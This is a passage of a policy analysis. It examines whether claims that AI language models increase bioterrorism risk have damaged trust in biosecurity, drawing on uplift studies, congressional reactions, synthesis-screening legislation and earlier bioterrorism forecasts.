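In *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a discussion of the post among effective altruists, one participant thought the accusation against Open Philanthropy mattered most. If it was true, the participant argued, the foundation had either supervised its grants badly or deliberately produced propaganda, and in either case did not deserve the movement's support. The participant wasn't sure the accusation was true, but thought it would be wrong to ignore it. The discussion also mentioned that RAND and Gryphon Scientific were writing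 up a comparison with ordinary internet search, which might improve the evidence.

A commenter on another copy of *Propaganda or Science* accepted much of the criticism, agreeing that existing papers lacked the controlled experiments needed to learn much either way and calling the research "unfortunately biased". But the commenter also thought 1a3orn had exaggerated in places and understated the case for risk.

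Later results have mostly supported the complaint about evidence. When researchers added an internet-only group in January 2024, they found no significant difference between the groups. Neither they nor 1a3orn could show that the policy paper was wrong about future models, since a forecast can be right even if the evidence cited for it is weak. Anthropic has since published much more about its tests, but outsiders still can't easily repeat them.

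The Reality of AI and Biorisk, published by Aidan Peppin and colleagues at the end of 2024, reviewed research on two possible dangers: language models that help people find information and plan, and biological design tools that help them make something new. Peppin and colleagues argued that determining whether AI increases the risk requires a sound account of how the harm would happen and a reliable way to test that account. They found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and openness.

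They also concluded that, on the available evidence, the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Their criticism of the studies does not support that conclusion, because studies that weak could not rule out a danger either.

Peppin and colleagues' conclusion about immediate risk applied to the models of 2024 and has not lasted. Within six months, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out uplift from its newest model. Their demand for better methods has held up. The two trials of February 2026 had different results, but both included internet-only groups and reported the uncertainty in their estimates.

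Several of the sceptical review's authors, including Peppin, worked at Cohere, which sells language models and might gain if regulators worried less about them. Another co-author, Sayash Kapoor, doubted the evidence about AI but signed the open letter on synthesis screening 18 months later.

### Suspicion of AI companies

In September 2026, Katelyn Jetelina asked in a newsletter reproduced by Portside whether warnings that AI could threaten humanity were a ploy to raise a company's value before a share sale. The warnings included one researcher's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe people out by 2030. She was not asking about biological weapons in particular, and her answer began with "I don't know".

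Jetelina was less suspicious about biology. She discussed the subject with Claire Dillavou, an epidemiologist who works in technology, and wrote that AI could speed up tasks that once took years of training, but that physical laboratory work would still be necessary for the foreseeable future. She then introduced Anthropic's five cases as examples of people already trying to use AI to do harm. This went further than Anthropic, which did not say that any of the scientists meant harm. Her doubts about the industry's motives evidently did not lead her to discount its evidence.

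An anonymous biologist was much angrier in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post from June 2026. The American government had just imposed export controls that stopped Anthropic from offering Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. The biologist thought Anthropic was partly to blame, because Amodei had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and called for government regulation. The biologist distrusted Anthropic and worried about the harm to biology. That distrust need not extend to people who run disease surveillance, but safeguards that block ordinary research give biologists a practical reason to resent the warnings used to justify them.

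### Is the danger overblown?

Al Mauroni, who writes about policy on biological and chemical weapons, objects more to what the warnings leave out than to who gives them. He grants that a model without safeguards could help with some of the work, but argues that an attacker would still struggle to obtain a suitable agent and spread it, a point he takes from a 2005 critique by Milton Leitenberg. He also asks why a disturbed loner would choose such a difficult method when guns are easy to buy, and challenges those who warn of AI-assisted terrorism to name a group that wants to attempt it.

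The question about motive is fair, and no uplift study answers it. Mauroni's account of the practical obstacles is incomplete. He shows that some steps remain hard, but making others easier could still raise the overall chance of success, especially for a group that can already do the hard ones.

Mauroni is sceptical about AI but supports other biosecurity protections. He questions how much the government should spend on a remote danger when a future pandemic is far more probable and could affect millions, and he would rather invest in broad laboratory biosecurity than worry about AI models. One reader who agreed that loners were unlikely to take this route also supported other protections, and was helping to write an article on how to develop screening systems against misuse.

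Mauroni wrote partly in response to specialists who accept the danger but think companies have misunderstood it. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, of a British think tank, complained that companies focus on a lone attacker with a virus and neglect states, organised groups, and chemical weapons. Junaid Nabi of RAND argued that American policy wrongly treats natural pandemics and engineered attacks as one problem. On that view, spending on ordinary pandemic preparedness can crowd out defences against an attack. Mauroni fears that spending on those defences will crowd out pandemic preparedness. Even specialists who reject the popular idea of a loner guided by a chatbot therefore disagree about where the money should go.

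Some virologists see hype in claims about what AI can do for their field. Traverse, Ozonoff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Virology*, call the prediction of future outbreaks one of the most common areas of overstatement. They say AI has already helped to analyse viral genomes and forecast which COVID variants would dominate, but can't make up for missing or unrepresentative data. They mention misuse only briefly, as a reason for safeguards and legal and ethical oversight. Biosecurity advocates could therefore damage their credibility by overstating AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

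MIT Technology Review's Japanese article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (roughly, "The day AI produces biological weapons", 2026) reports that quite a few scientists think existing protections are sufficient. Someone can hold that view and still think AI helps with making biological weapons, if they believe it lowers one barrier but trust the others to hold.

Specialists who take the danger seriously often qualify their warnings. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warns that AI could help attackers act faster and could help people create pathogens worse than those in nature. But it calls the timing uncertain, and says such pathogens could be feasible within a few years if adequate guardrails are not in place. In May 2026, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* still described the gap between what AI can compute and what people can carry out in a laboratory as a significant constraint. The physician Gounder,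 who was "very, very worried" by Anthropic's five cases, also pointed to gaps that would exist without AI, in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research.

### What the 2026 survey measured

The 70 per cent figure that circulated in September 2026 comes from a much smaller group than the news coverage suggested. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology between April and July (*AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Only 25 of them, mostly specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, answered the section on chemical and biological weapons. Of those who answered the question, 33 per cent said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, and 37 per cent expected it to within two to three years. Another 12 per cent thought it was unlikely ever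 to do so.

These percentages fit 24 answers, with eight, nine and three in the three groups. Even if the 24 were a random sample, the true share behind the 70 per cent could be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent. The sample was not random, because the institute recruited people through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and paid $150 to those who finished. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey, though the survey's authors say they alone are responsible for the analysis. People who already worry about AI may also have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions.

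In their other answers, respondents were worried but often disagreed. Fifty-two per cent thought AI favoured attackers over defenders in chemical and biological weapons, and 12 per cent thought the reverse. In written answers, respondents broadly agreed that AI could already design pathogens, but disagreed about whether this posed a real danger. One wrote that design mattered far less than the ability to produce a pathogen and use it in an effective attack. Respondents also disagreed about whether small groups or state programmes were the main threat. The largest group, 36 per cent, thought AI would do most to reduce the danger through disease surveillance and early warning, which overlaps with the area where Traverse and colleagues think enthusiasm exceeds the evidence.

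*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, had a similar problem. It announced that "a majority of national security experts" put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. The majority was 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both relevant questions, or about 34 of the 111 participants.

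Another survey asked biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic. *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict* reports that the average expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent with AI. Such figures show that many specialists take the danger seriously, but they are judgements about an event with almost no precedent, so they can't confirm that the danger has increased.

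None of these surveys measured trust in biosecurity, and there appears to be no published survey on whether claims about AI have changed it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about the danger rather than the people who warn of it, but some respondents volunteered that they distrusted AI companies. One predicted that companies would keep manipulating the definitions of advanced AI "to create hype for investment". To find out whether biosecurity has lost credibility, researchers would have to survey similar groups more than once, with separate questions about pandemic specialists, their funders and AI companies.

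The clearest case of a damaged label comes from AI safety, a neighbouring field. Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of complex systems at Delft University of Technology, told Politico in 2023 that he no longer wanted to call his work "AI safety" because effective altruists had taken over the discussion and it was "a tainted word now". Connell and the anonymous biosecurity researchers in the same article complained that a funder was distorting their field's priorities, which suggests they still wanted to protect the field.

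## How did policymakers react?

American officials expressed many doubts about AI and biological weapons between 2023 and 2026, but they mostly directed them at AI safety research, AI companies and particular AI laws. Some of the doubters wanted tighter controls on the physical tools needed to make a weapon. If these doubts had reduced support for biosecurity in government, the same officials should also have turned against measures such as synthesis screening, or stopped listening to the people who ask for them.

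### The House letter

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to the director of NIST, the standards agency. Biden's order had created an AI Safety Institute there, which would soon fund outside researchers. The six wanted NIST to award the money openly, hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, and brief the committee. They complained that findings in AI safety are "often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from answering expert criticism (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They also did not want NIST to pay for invalid tests or for research that companies would keep secret (Nextgov, *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*).

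*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico article, reports that the lawmakers used a footnote to list RAND's recent report on AI and biological risks as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. A RAND spokesperson objected that the report had gone through the institute's usual quality checks, including peer review, according to a later version of the article carried by technoartistsnews (2023), *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank*. Both statements may be true, since a research institute's own review is not the same as a journal's.

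The footnote referred to the preliminary report of October 2023, which had no results for people using only the internet. RAND published its controlled exercise six weeks after the letter, so the lawmakers were objecting to the quality of the research rather than reacting to a disappointing result.

In the passages that Foushee's office released or reporters quoted, the lawmakers neither play down the danger of pandemics nor ask NIST to do less about them. Their immediate complaint was about procedure. On 2 November, NIST had told committee staff that it planned to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition. It then did not mention the plan at a public session or at a later briefing for congressional staff. The lawmakers did not name the groups, but two people told Politico that one was RAND. NIST would not confirm this. It said it had made no decisions and was looking at ways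 to hold a competition.

The letter is good evidence that a weak AI study can hurt the reputation of the institute behind it, but poor evidence that the damage spread to biosecurity. In April 2024, after RAND's null result became public, members of Congress from both parties and both chambers wrote to the White House science office, urging it to produce a synthesis screening framework. They gave AI as one reason for concern about access to dangerous biology, and Rich McCormick, a Republican on the House's AI task force, called it crucial to stop malicious people from using AI to endanger daily life (Office of Rep. Julia Brownley, 2024). NIST also kept working on the subject, and updated its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* programme page in August 2026.

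### RAND's money and the Biden order

RAND's warnings had been very effective in Congress at first. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, told a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, especially in biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, another Politico article.

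The same article reported that in April 2023 Alstott had circulated a proposal to license advanced AI, saying that about 40 congressional staff had already seen it. That month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risks, and in May it gave another $10 million for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend both gifts. He also joined a trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

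RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that strict rules prevented any funder from influencing the institute's analysis, and that RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts of interest. Hiday said Alstott had asked people to keep the proposal off the internet because it was not yet final. It was also not a RAND report, as Alstott had stressed at the time.

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in September 2024 that RAND had played "an outsized role" in drafting Executive Order 14110, particularly Section 4 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND had said that it provided initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico had reported that RAND staff supplied written drafts. Cruz also noted that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress a few weeks earlier.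 The overlap shows how closely the White House and RAND agreed, but the White House could also have taken the ideas from public testimony.

Cruz asked RAND to explain its role, name the staff who had worked on the order, and list its federal money for research on AI or misinformation. In the letter, he accused the Biden administration of using AI rules to censor Americans and protect established companies, and RAND of helping. He did not complain about biosecurity, even though Section 4 also contained the instructions on synthesis screening. He put Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND at $16 million, leaving out the $10 million for biosecurity. His figure matches the $5.5 million for AI plus a further $10.5 million that October, which is recorded in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

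After becoming the committee's chairman, Cruz opened a similar inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had also supported the Biden order. The inquiry, announced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, suggests that he objected to both organisations because they supported regulating AI.

New records released under the Freedom of Information Act revived the controversy in April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used them to describe how Matheny, while at the White House in 2021 and 2022, had recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. Matheny had founded CSET, and Open Philanthropy financed almost all of it. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's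 salary, but the government reimbursed the university.

Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but printed none. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, so these ties don't show that anyone took instructions.

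Matheny left the White House more than a year before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so the documents contain nothing new about who wrote it. The main policy the Examiner discusses is the restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which has little to do with pandemics.

The controversy did not end RAND's work in this area. Open Philanthropy later gave it another $6 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists $2.5 million more in May 2025. In January 2026, RAND helped bring 22 experts to Washington to work through three scenarios of biological threats involving AI, mattsbiodefense reported. But private donations and invited experts are a poor measure of RAND's standing in government, because officials who quietly discount its advice leave few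 records of doing so.

### Who used the null results?

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, recommended that the government monitor open models for risks but not restrict those then available (NTIA, 2024).

*Public Safety*, the chapter on risks in NTIA's report, cites RAND's 2024 study in five footnotes. Some of these citations are careful. For instance, NTIA cites the study to support the statement that it remains unclear how much open models add to what people can find with closed models or search engines, which is a fair reading of a small null result.

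After calling the question unclear, NTIA treats it as settled a few paragraphs later: "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks". It cites no study for this. The footnote mentions only a possible counterexample, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

RAND's study was also an awkward source for a report about open models, because it tested models with their safeguards on. The chapter does not cite OpenAI's study, which was more relevant because it included a version of GPT-4 without safeguards.

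Although uplift had not been proven, NTIA warned that future models might be dangerous and that capable biological design tools deserved attention whatever their size. It also pointed out that information may not be the main obstacle, because an attacker still has to physically make the biological agent. Advocates of synthesis screening make the same point.

The null results played a less direct part in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. The bill would have required developers to test whether their models could cause catastrophic harm, including by helping someone make a biological weapon, and made them liable for some failures. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee and a signatory of the 2023 letter to NIST, urged the bill's author to set it aside. She wrote in her letter of 7 August that there was "little scientific evidence" that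 advanced models cause mass casualties or help to create weapons (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

Lofgren cited a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues for that claim. Kapoor, a critic of AI hype, later signed the open letter for synthesis screening. Lofgren's letter does not cite RAND or OpenAI, but it does cite NTIA's recommendation on open models. RAND's result therefore reached the California debate second-hand, through an NTIA report that had overstated it in one place.

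Eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Lofgren, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom a week later. They said that methods for understanding AI risks were immature and that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight, wrote to the speaker of the state assembly. Their letter repeats word for word a sentence about disagreement over definitions within AI safety from the 2023 letter to NIST. Its footnotes cite an article by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, who both criticize effective altruism's influence on AI policy, but none of the uplift studies.

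Lofgren's strongest argument was that the bill would have made developers responsible for checking their models before anyone had agreed on a reliable way to do so. A supporter could reply that companies will develop better tests sooner if the law requires testing. The 2024 null results do little to settle this disagreement, since they concern models from 2023 and the bill was mainly about models that companies had not yet built.

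Lofgren and Eshoo doubted the AI evidence and opposed the AI bill, but they did not dismiss the biological danger. They wanted the country to concentrate on federal rules to "control physical tools needed to create these physical threats", the kind of protection that biosecurity specialists had wanted for years.

Other opponents had different reasons. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would burden start-ups and violate the constitution, and that creating biological weapons was already a crime. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Lofgren welcomed the veto and said that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

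Biosecurity specialists kept asking for both AI rules and screening. In August 2024, Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* reported that experts at OpenAI and RAND said current language models did not increase the risk of a biological weapon. That claim went beyond what either organization's study had shown. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied that governments should listen to developers about what the next generation might do. Cicero and her co-authors wanted governments to test powerful biological models before release. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University thought researchers should first learn what such models can do in a laboratory. She and Cicero disagreed about when to regulate AI, but neither argued for spending less on biosecurity.

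### What happened to synthesis screening

Screening is a good test of whether biosecurity lost support, because Biden had explicitly tied screening to AI. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, officials who thought the AI warnings had been hype could have dropped screening. Instead, the administration renewed the funding condition in May and put a screening requirement in its AI Action Plan that summer.

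A new federal policy appeared more than a year after the deadline the science office had missed. On 23 November 2026, Newsroom America listed the policy among the subjects of a technology update from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the policy a workable system for federally funded science and asks Congress to cover everyone else.

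On 29 January 2026, Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. It would have the commerce secretary write binding rules on gene synthesis screening. According to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, every supplier selling to American customers would have to screen, and the rules would include audits and attempts to trick the suppliers' systems. The article also mentions a second bipartisan bill, which would give NIST work on DNA standards.

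Supporters of the Cotton–Klobuchar bill gave different reasons for it:

- Office of Sen. Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) presents it as a way to keep American biotechnology away from "bad actors" and free it from outdated policies.
- Rocco, in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, announced the support of the AI policy group ARI and stressed that AI makes dangerous sequences easier to design and acquire.
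- Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, trace it partly to a recommendation from the congressional commission on biotechnology, and say the country lacks clear oversight of biological risks.
- Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised it for setting standards that many leading American companies already follow.

Only ARI put AI first. If the AI argument failed, the bill would lose only one of its selling points. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum for screening to national security concerns in both parties, industry support for legal requirements, and biosecurity incidents. Its author works at the Johns Hopkins centre, which campaigns for screening, so it may be optimistic about that momentum. But an analysis for the California Legislature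 reports that supporters of a state bill, AB 1864, also relied on incidents, citing an illegal laboratory discovered in the town of Reedley in 2023 and a Japanese cult's failed attempts to make biological weapons in the 1990s.

The federal bill had not become law by late November 2026. The Senate had sent it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. This is the most obvious place where hostility to RAND and the Biden order could hurt a biosecurity measure, but there is no public sign that it has. Most bills never get out of committee, so ten months without a law is weak evidence of distrust. Hopkins names congressional gridlock as one of the main obstacles to screening. Stronger evidence would be a member of Congress opposing the bill on the grounds that the AI warnings were overblown, but none appears to have done so.

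Wider cuts are also a simpler explanation for some of the delays. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (February 2025) reported that even basic AI goals with bipartisan support had stalled while the administration planned cuts at technology and science agencies. NIST's AI safety staff expected dismissals, but so did the staff who handled semiconductor programmes. Doubts about chatbots and viruses can't explain cuts to semiconductor programmes, or the health department's loss of nearly a quarter of its staff.

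A poor reputation could still make a programme easier to cut once cuts are under way. Researchers could test this by comparing what happened to biosecurity programmes that officials had justified by citing claims about AI with what happened to similar programmes justified on other grounds. Without such a comparison, the public-health cuts are weak evidence for or against this effect.

Because screening was part of the Biden order, suppliers and scientists spent much of 2025 and 2026 without settled federal rules. A link to AI can hurt screening in this way even if nobody in government has lost trust in the people who recommend it.

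### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules they have to follow to their own advantage. Critics of AI regulation had alleged regulatory capture since at least 2023, when Raji told Politico that a licensing system would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would put extra costs on those companies and so help smaller rivals. Lofgren and Eshoo repeated the concern in their letter about SB 1047, warning that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulators.

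In December 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had used the phrase about Amodei's latest proposals for regulating leading AI companies. His accusation does not seem to have extended to biosecurity groups or synthesis screening. A screening law would do little to protect Anthropic or OpenAI from competitors, because it would regulate companies that sell DNA.

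Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks of screening policy. Large DNA suppliers that already screen their orders would be best placed to gain, since a law would impose the same costs on cheaper rivals that don't. That is a reason to write the rules carefully, but it doesn't depend on whether chatbots help novices. However, anyone who wanted to extend Sacks's accusation to biosecurity could point to the open letter of June 2026, which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI signed alongside those of NTI and the Johns Hopkins centre.

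## What happened after earlier warnings of bioterrorism?

From the mid-1990s, American officials and specialists often warned that terrorists would soon attack with disease, and some named dates that have now passed. If exaggeration reduces support for biosecurity, that support should have fallen in the years that followed.

### Leitenberg's critique

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, made the most detailed case that the warnings were overblown. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), a monograph for the US Army War College, he wrote that the risk had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" for a decade. Mauroni now uses the monograph to argue against warnings about AI.

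Leitenberg first looked at governments. American officials had counted four countries with offensive biological weapons programmes in 1972, ten in 1989 and thirteen in 2001, and most commentators described a steady rise. By 2005, South Africa and Iraq had ended their programmes, the United States had dropped its charge against Cuba, and American and British teams had found that Libya never had a programme. The total had therefore fallen by a quarter to a third, partly because some of the earlier estimates had been wrong. Leitenberg knew of no state that had helped terrorists get biological weapons.

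Terrorist groups had accomplished even less. One database listed a single death in the United States from biological or chemical terrorism between 1900 and 2000. Hoaxes were far more common than real events, and some analysts had counted them as attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make biological weapons despite having plenty of money and spending four years trying. Al-Qaeda had help from a scientist with a doctorate, but apparently never obtained a dangerous strain before American forces reached its camps in Afghanistan.

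The major exception was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. In 2005 Leitenberg argued that people could learn little about terrorist groups from the letters until the sender was identified. In 2008 the FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, who had worked in the army's biodefence laboratory for 27 years and died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the letters are weak evidence of what an outside group could do, but they show that one trained person can carry out a deadly attack.

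### Errors in the official scenarios

Much of the alarm came from exercises in which officials rehearsed responses to imaginary attacks. In Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise in June 2001, the organisers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. Leitenberg put the historical average at three. In the third round of infection, one initial case leads to 1,000 new cases at the higher rate and 27 at the lower one. The organisers' assumption therefore left the players little chance of containing the outbreak, whatever they did.

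The organisers of a 2005 exercise, Atlantic Storm, used the lower rate, but they gave a small al-Qaeda splinter group skills that Leitenberg thought no terrorist group had or would soon acquire. Two of the exercise's creators defended this by citing a Pentagon project in which, they said, about four people, only one with any training in biology, had made a harmless imitation of a biological weapon. Leitenberg replied that eight to ten people had worked on site, many with postgraduate degrees, while four or five experienced weapons specialists checked for mistakes. The Pentagon had wanted the team to succeed so that it could learn what traces such work leaves behind. Like the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, the project was later used as evidence on a question it could not settle.

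An exercise with an implausible beginning can still be good practice for hospitals and governments, but treating it as evidence of the danger is a problem. In a later chapter, *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg reports that the Dark Winter exercise influenced both Vice President Dick Cheney and the Bush administration's push for a national smallpox vaccination programme.

### The harms, and the replies

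Leitenberg blamed exaggeration for several kinds of harm, including giving terrorists the idea of using biological weapons. In April 1999 al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to a deputy that the group had learned of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. The message is good evidence that public warnings attracted al-Qaeda's interest, but it doesn't show that the group would never have thought of the idea otherwise.

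Leitenberg also thought the money was going to the wrong danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, was due to receive $1.76 billion for biodefence research in 2006 but planned to spend only $120 million on influenza. He thought some of the defensive research was so close to weapons development that it risked breaking the Biological Weapons Convention and encouraging other countries to do the same. The increase in funding also gave many more people access to dangerous agents. Leitenberg estimated that several hundred scientists had worked with them before 2001, and by August 2008 the government had authorised 14,797 people at 399 institutions to do so.

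Leitenberg complained that Congress and the White House had believed the warnings and acted on them. That is nearly the opposite of a loss of credibility, which is not on this list.

Gerald Epstein offered a serious defence of the spending when he told Congress in February 2005 that terrorists' current capabilities mattered less because defences take years to build and biotechnology was spreading quickly. Epstein thought this spread would "inevitably" bring weapons within reach of people who wanted them. Leitenberg replied only that "inevitably" is longer than several years. That was too brief, a complaint that Alan Pearson of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington nonprofit, had already made about Leitenberg's previous book. In *Bioweapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Pearson agreed that a major attack was probably unlikely for some time, but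 thought the chance might be greater than Leitenberg believed. He also pointed out that critics who called the past a poor guide to terrorism kept citing Aum Shinrikyo themselves.

According to Leitenberg, others accepted that the threat was exaggerated but argued that governments would not otherwise pay for preparation. If so, these advocates knowingly took the same risk with their reputation that critics now see in claims about AI.

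### The microbiologists' revolt

The nearest precedent for a revolt by scientists against biosecurity claims is an open letter to NIH director Elias Zerhouni, which *Science* published on 4 March 2005. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* counted 758 signatories, all of whom had received NIH grants to study bacteria and fungi or had helped to award them. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers University microbiologist who organised the letter, called it a vote of no confidence.

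The signatories compared grants from 1996 to 2000 with grants from 2001 to January 2005. Grants for work on the bacteria most feared as weapons rose from 33 to 497. Grants for other disease-causing bacteria fell by 27 per cent, from 627 to 457, and grants for the harmless species that biologists use in basic research fell by 41 per cent, from 490 to 289. They concluded that biodefence was diverting money from work that mattered more to public health.

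Two weeks later, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that distributed most of the money, replied. In its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), NIAID argued that no money had been diverted. It said the government had decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on biodefence research, and that another department would have received the money if NIH had not. NIAID's budget for everything else had grown by 52 per cent, from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005.

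NIAID also found faults in the scientists' count. The scientists had looked at grants from only four review panels, when as many as 30 handled work of this kind. Their second period was also eight months shorter than their first, which would lower the number of grants even if the yearly rate had not changed. The shorter period explains only part of the drop. Grants per year still fell by about 16 per cent for other disease-causing bacteria and about 32 per cent for harmless species. The missing panels are a bigger problem, because the lost grants may have gone through them.

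NIAID had the stronger case on the total, but its figures did not fully address the complaint. Its budget outside biodefence included AIDS research, which could grow while basic bacteriology shrank. NIAID said that grants for studying how bacteria work had risen overall, but it did not separate biodefence grants from the rest. The number of its research grants outside biodefence also started to fall, from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, which NIAID attributed to inflation and a flat budget.

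Miller, in *NIH scientists criticize agency*, reported that 77 of NIH's own scientists had also written to Zerhouni about funding for basic science, although they avoided blaming biodefence. Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers of both letters. But a Washington Post editorial criticised the microbiologists for failing to take security officials' warnings seriously, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005).

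Two years later Ebright said that NIH had made no substantive change to its policy or funding. Ross (2007), in *Misdirection of National Institutes of Health Research Priorities*, gives only Ebright's side, but also reports that the signatories had asked NIH to start new programmes in basic microbiology and to widen its definition of biodefence to include it. They resented how officials divided the money, but they did not ask Congress to stop providing it, and some would have been happy to receive it under the biodefence label.

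### The forecast for 2013

Forecasts with dates are easier to judge. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg, 2009) opens with a 1961 forecast that, "barring a miracle", nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological warfare would devastate the United States by 1980. In January 2005 Bill Frist, then the Republican leader in the Senate, predicted an "inevitable" bioterror attack within ten years.

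The best-known forecast came in December 2008 from a commission that Congress had set up to study weapons of mass destruction, led by former senators Bob Graham, a Democrat, and Jim Talent, a Republican. They warned that unless the world acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013, and that it was more likely to be biological than nuclear. Graham said in *Statement of Senator Bob Graham* that chemical and radiological attacks counted too. A chance of more than half over five years is equivalent to roughly 13 per cent or more each year.

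Critics attacked the forecast immediately. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that the commission had written over 100 pages without explaining how it reached "more likely than not". Jane Harman, a Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism risk, said it was time to "retire the fear card". In an interview included in the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, commission member Henry Sokolski said the forecast depended on a government estimate under which the attack might be a single letter that killed one or several people. Most people who saw the headlines would have imagined a larger attack.

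In January 2010, Graham and Talent repeated the forecast in the WMD Commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism*. They said the director of national intelligence had publicly endorsed it, and they gave the government an F for its ability to respond to a biological attack. The commission had accepted in 2008 that terrorists' biological skills were "rudimentary", but Graham and Talent now wrote that for terrorists, making and using biological weapons was "well within their present capabilities". Their next sentence made this depend on al-Qaeda recruiting skilled scientists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) accused the commission of exaggerating, though it conceded that scientific progress might gradually bring such weapons closer to terrorists' reach.

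The deadline passed without a mass-casualty biological attack. In 2013 people in the United States mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Barack Obama and others, but nobody died. On the loosest reading, such letters might count as use of a biological weapon by terrorists, but they were nothing like the attack Graham and Talent had described in 2010, which would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". Western governments attributed the worst chemical attack of those years, in Syria in August 2013, to the Syrian army.

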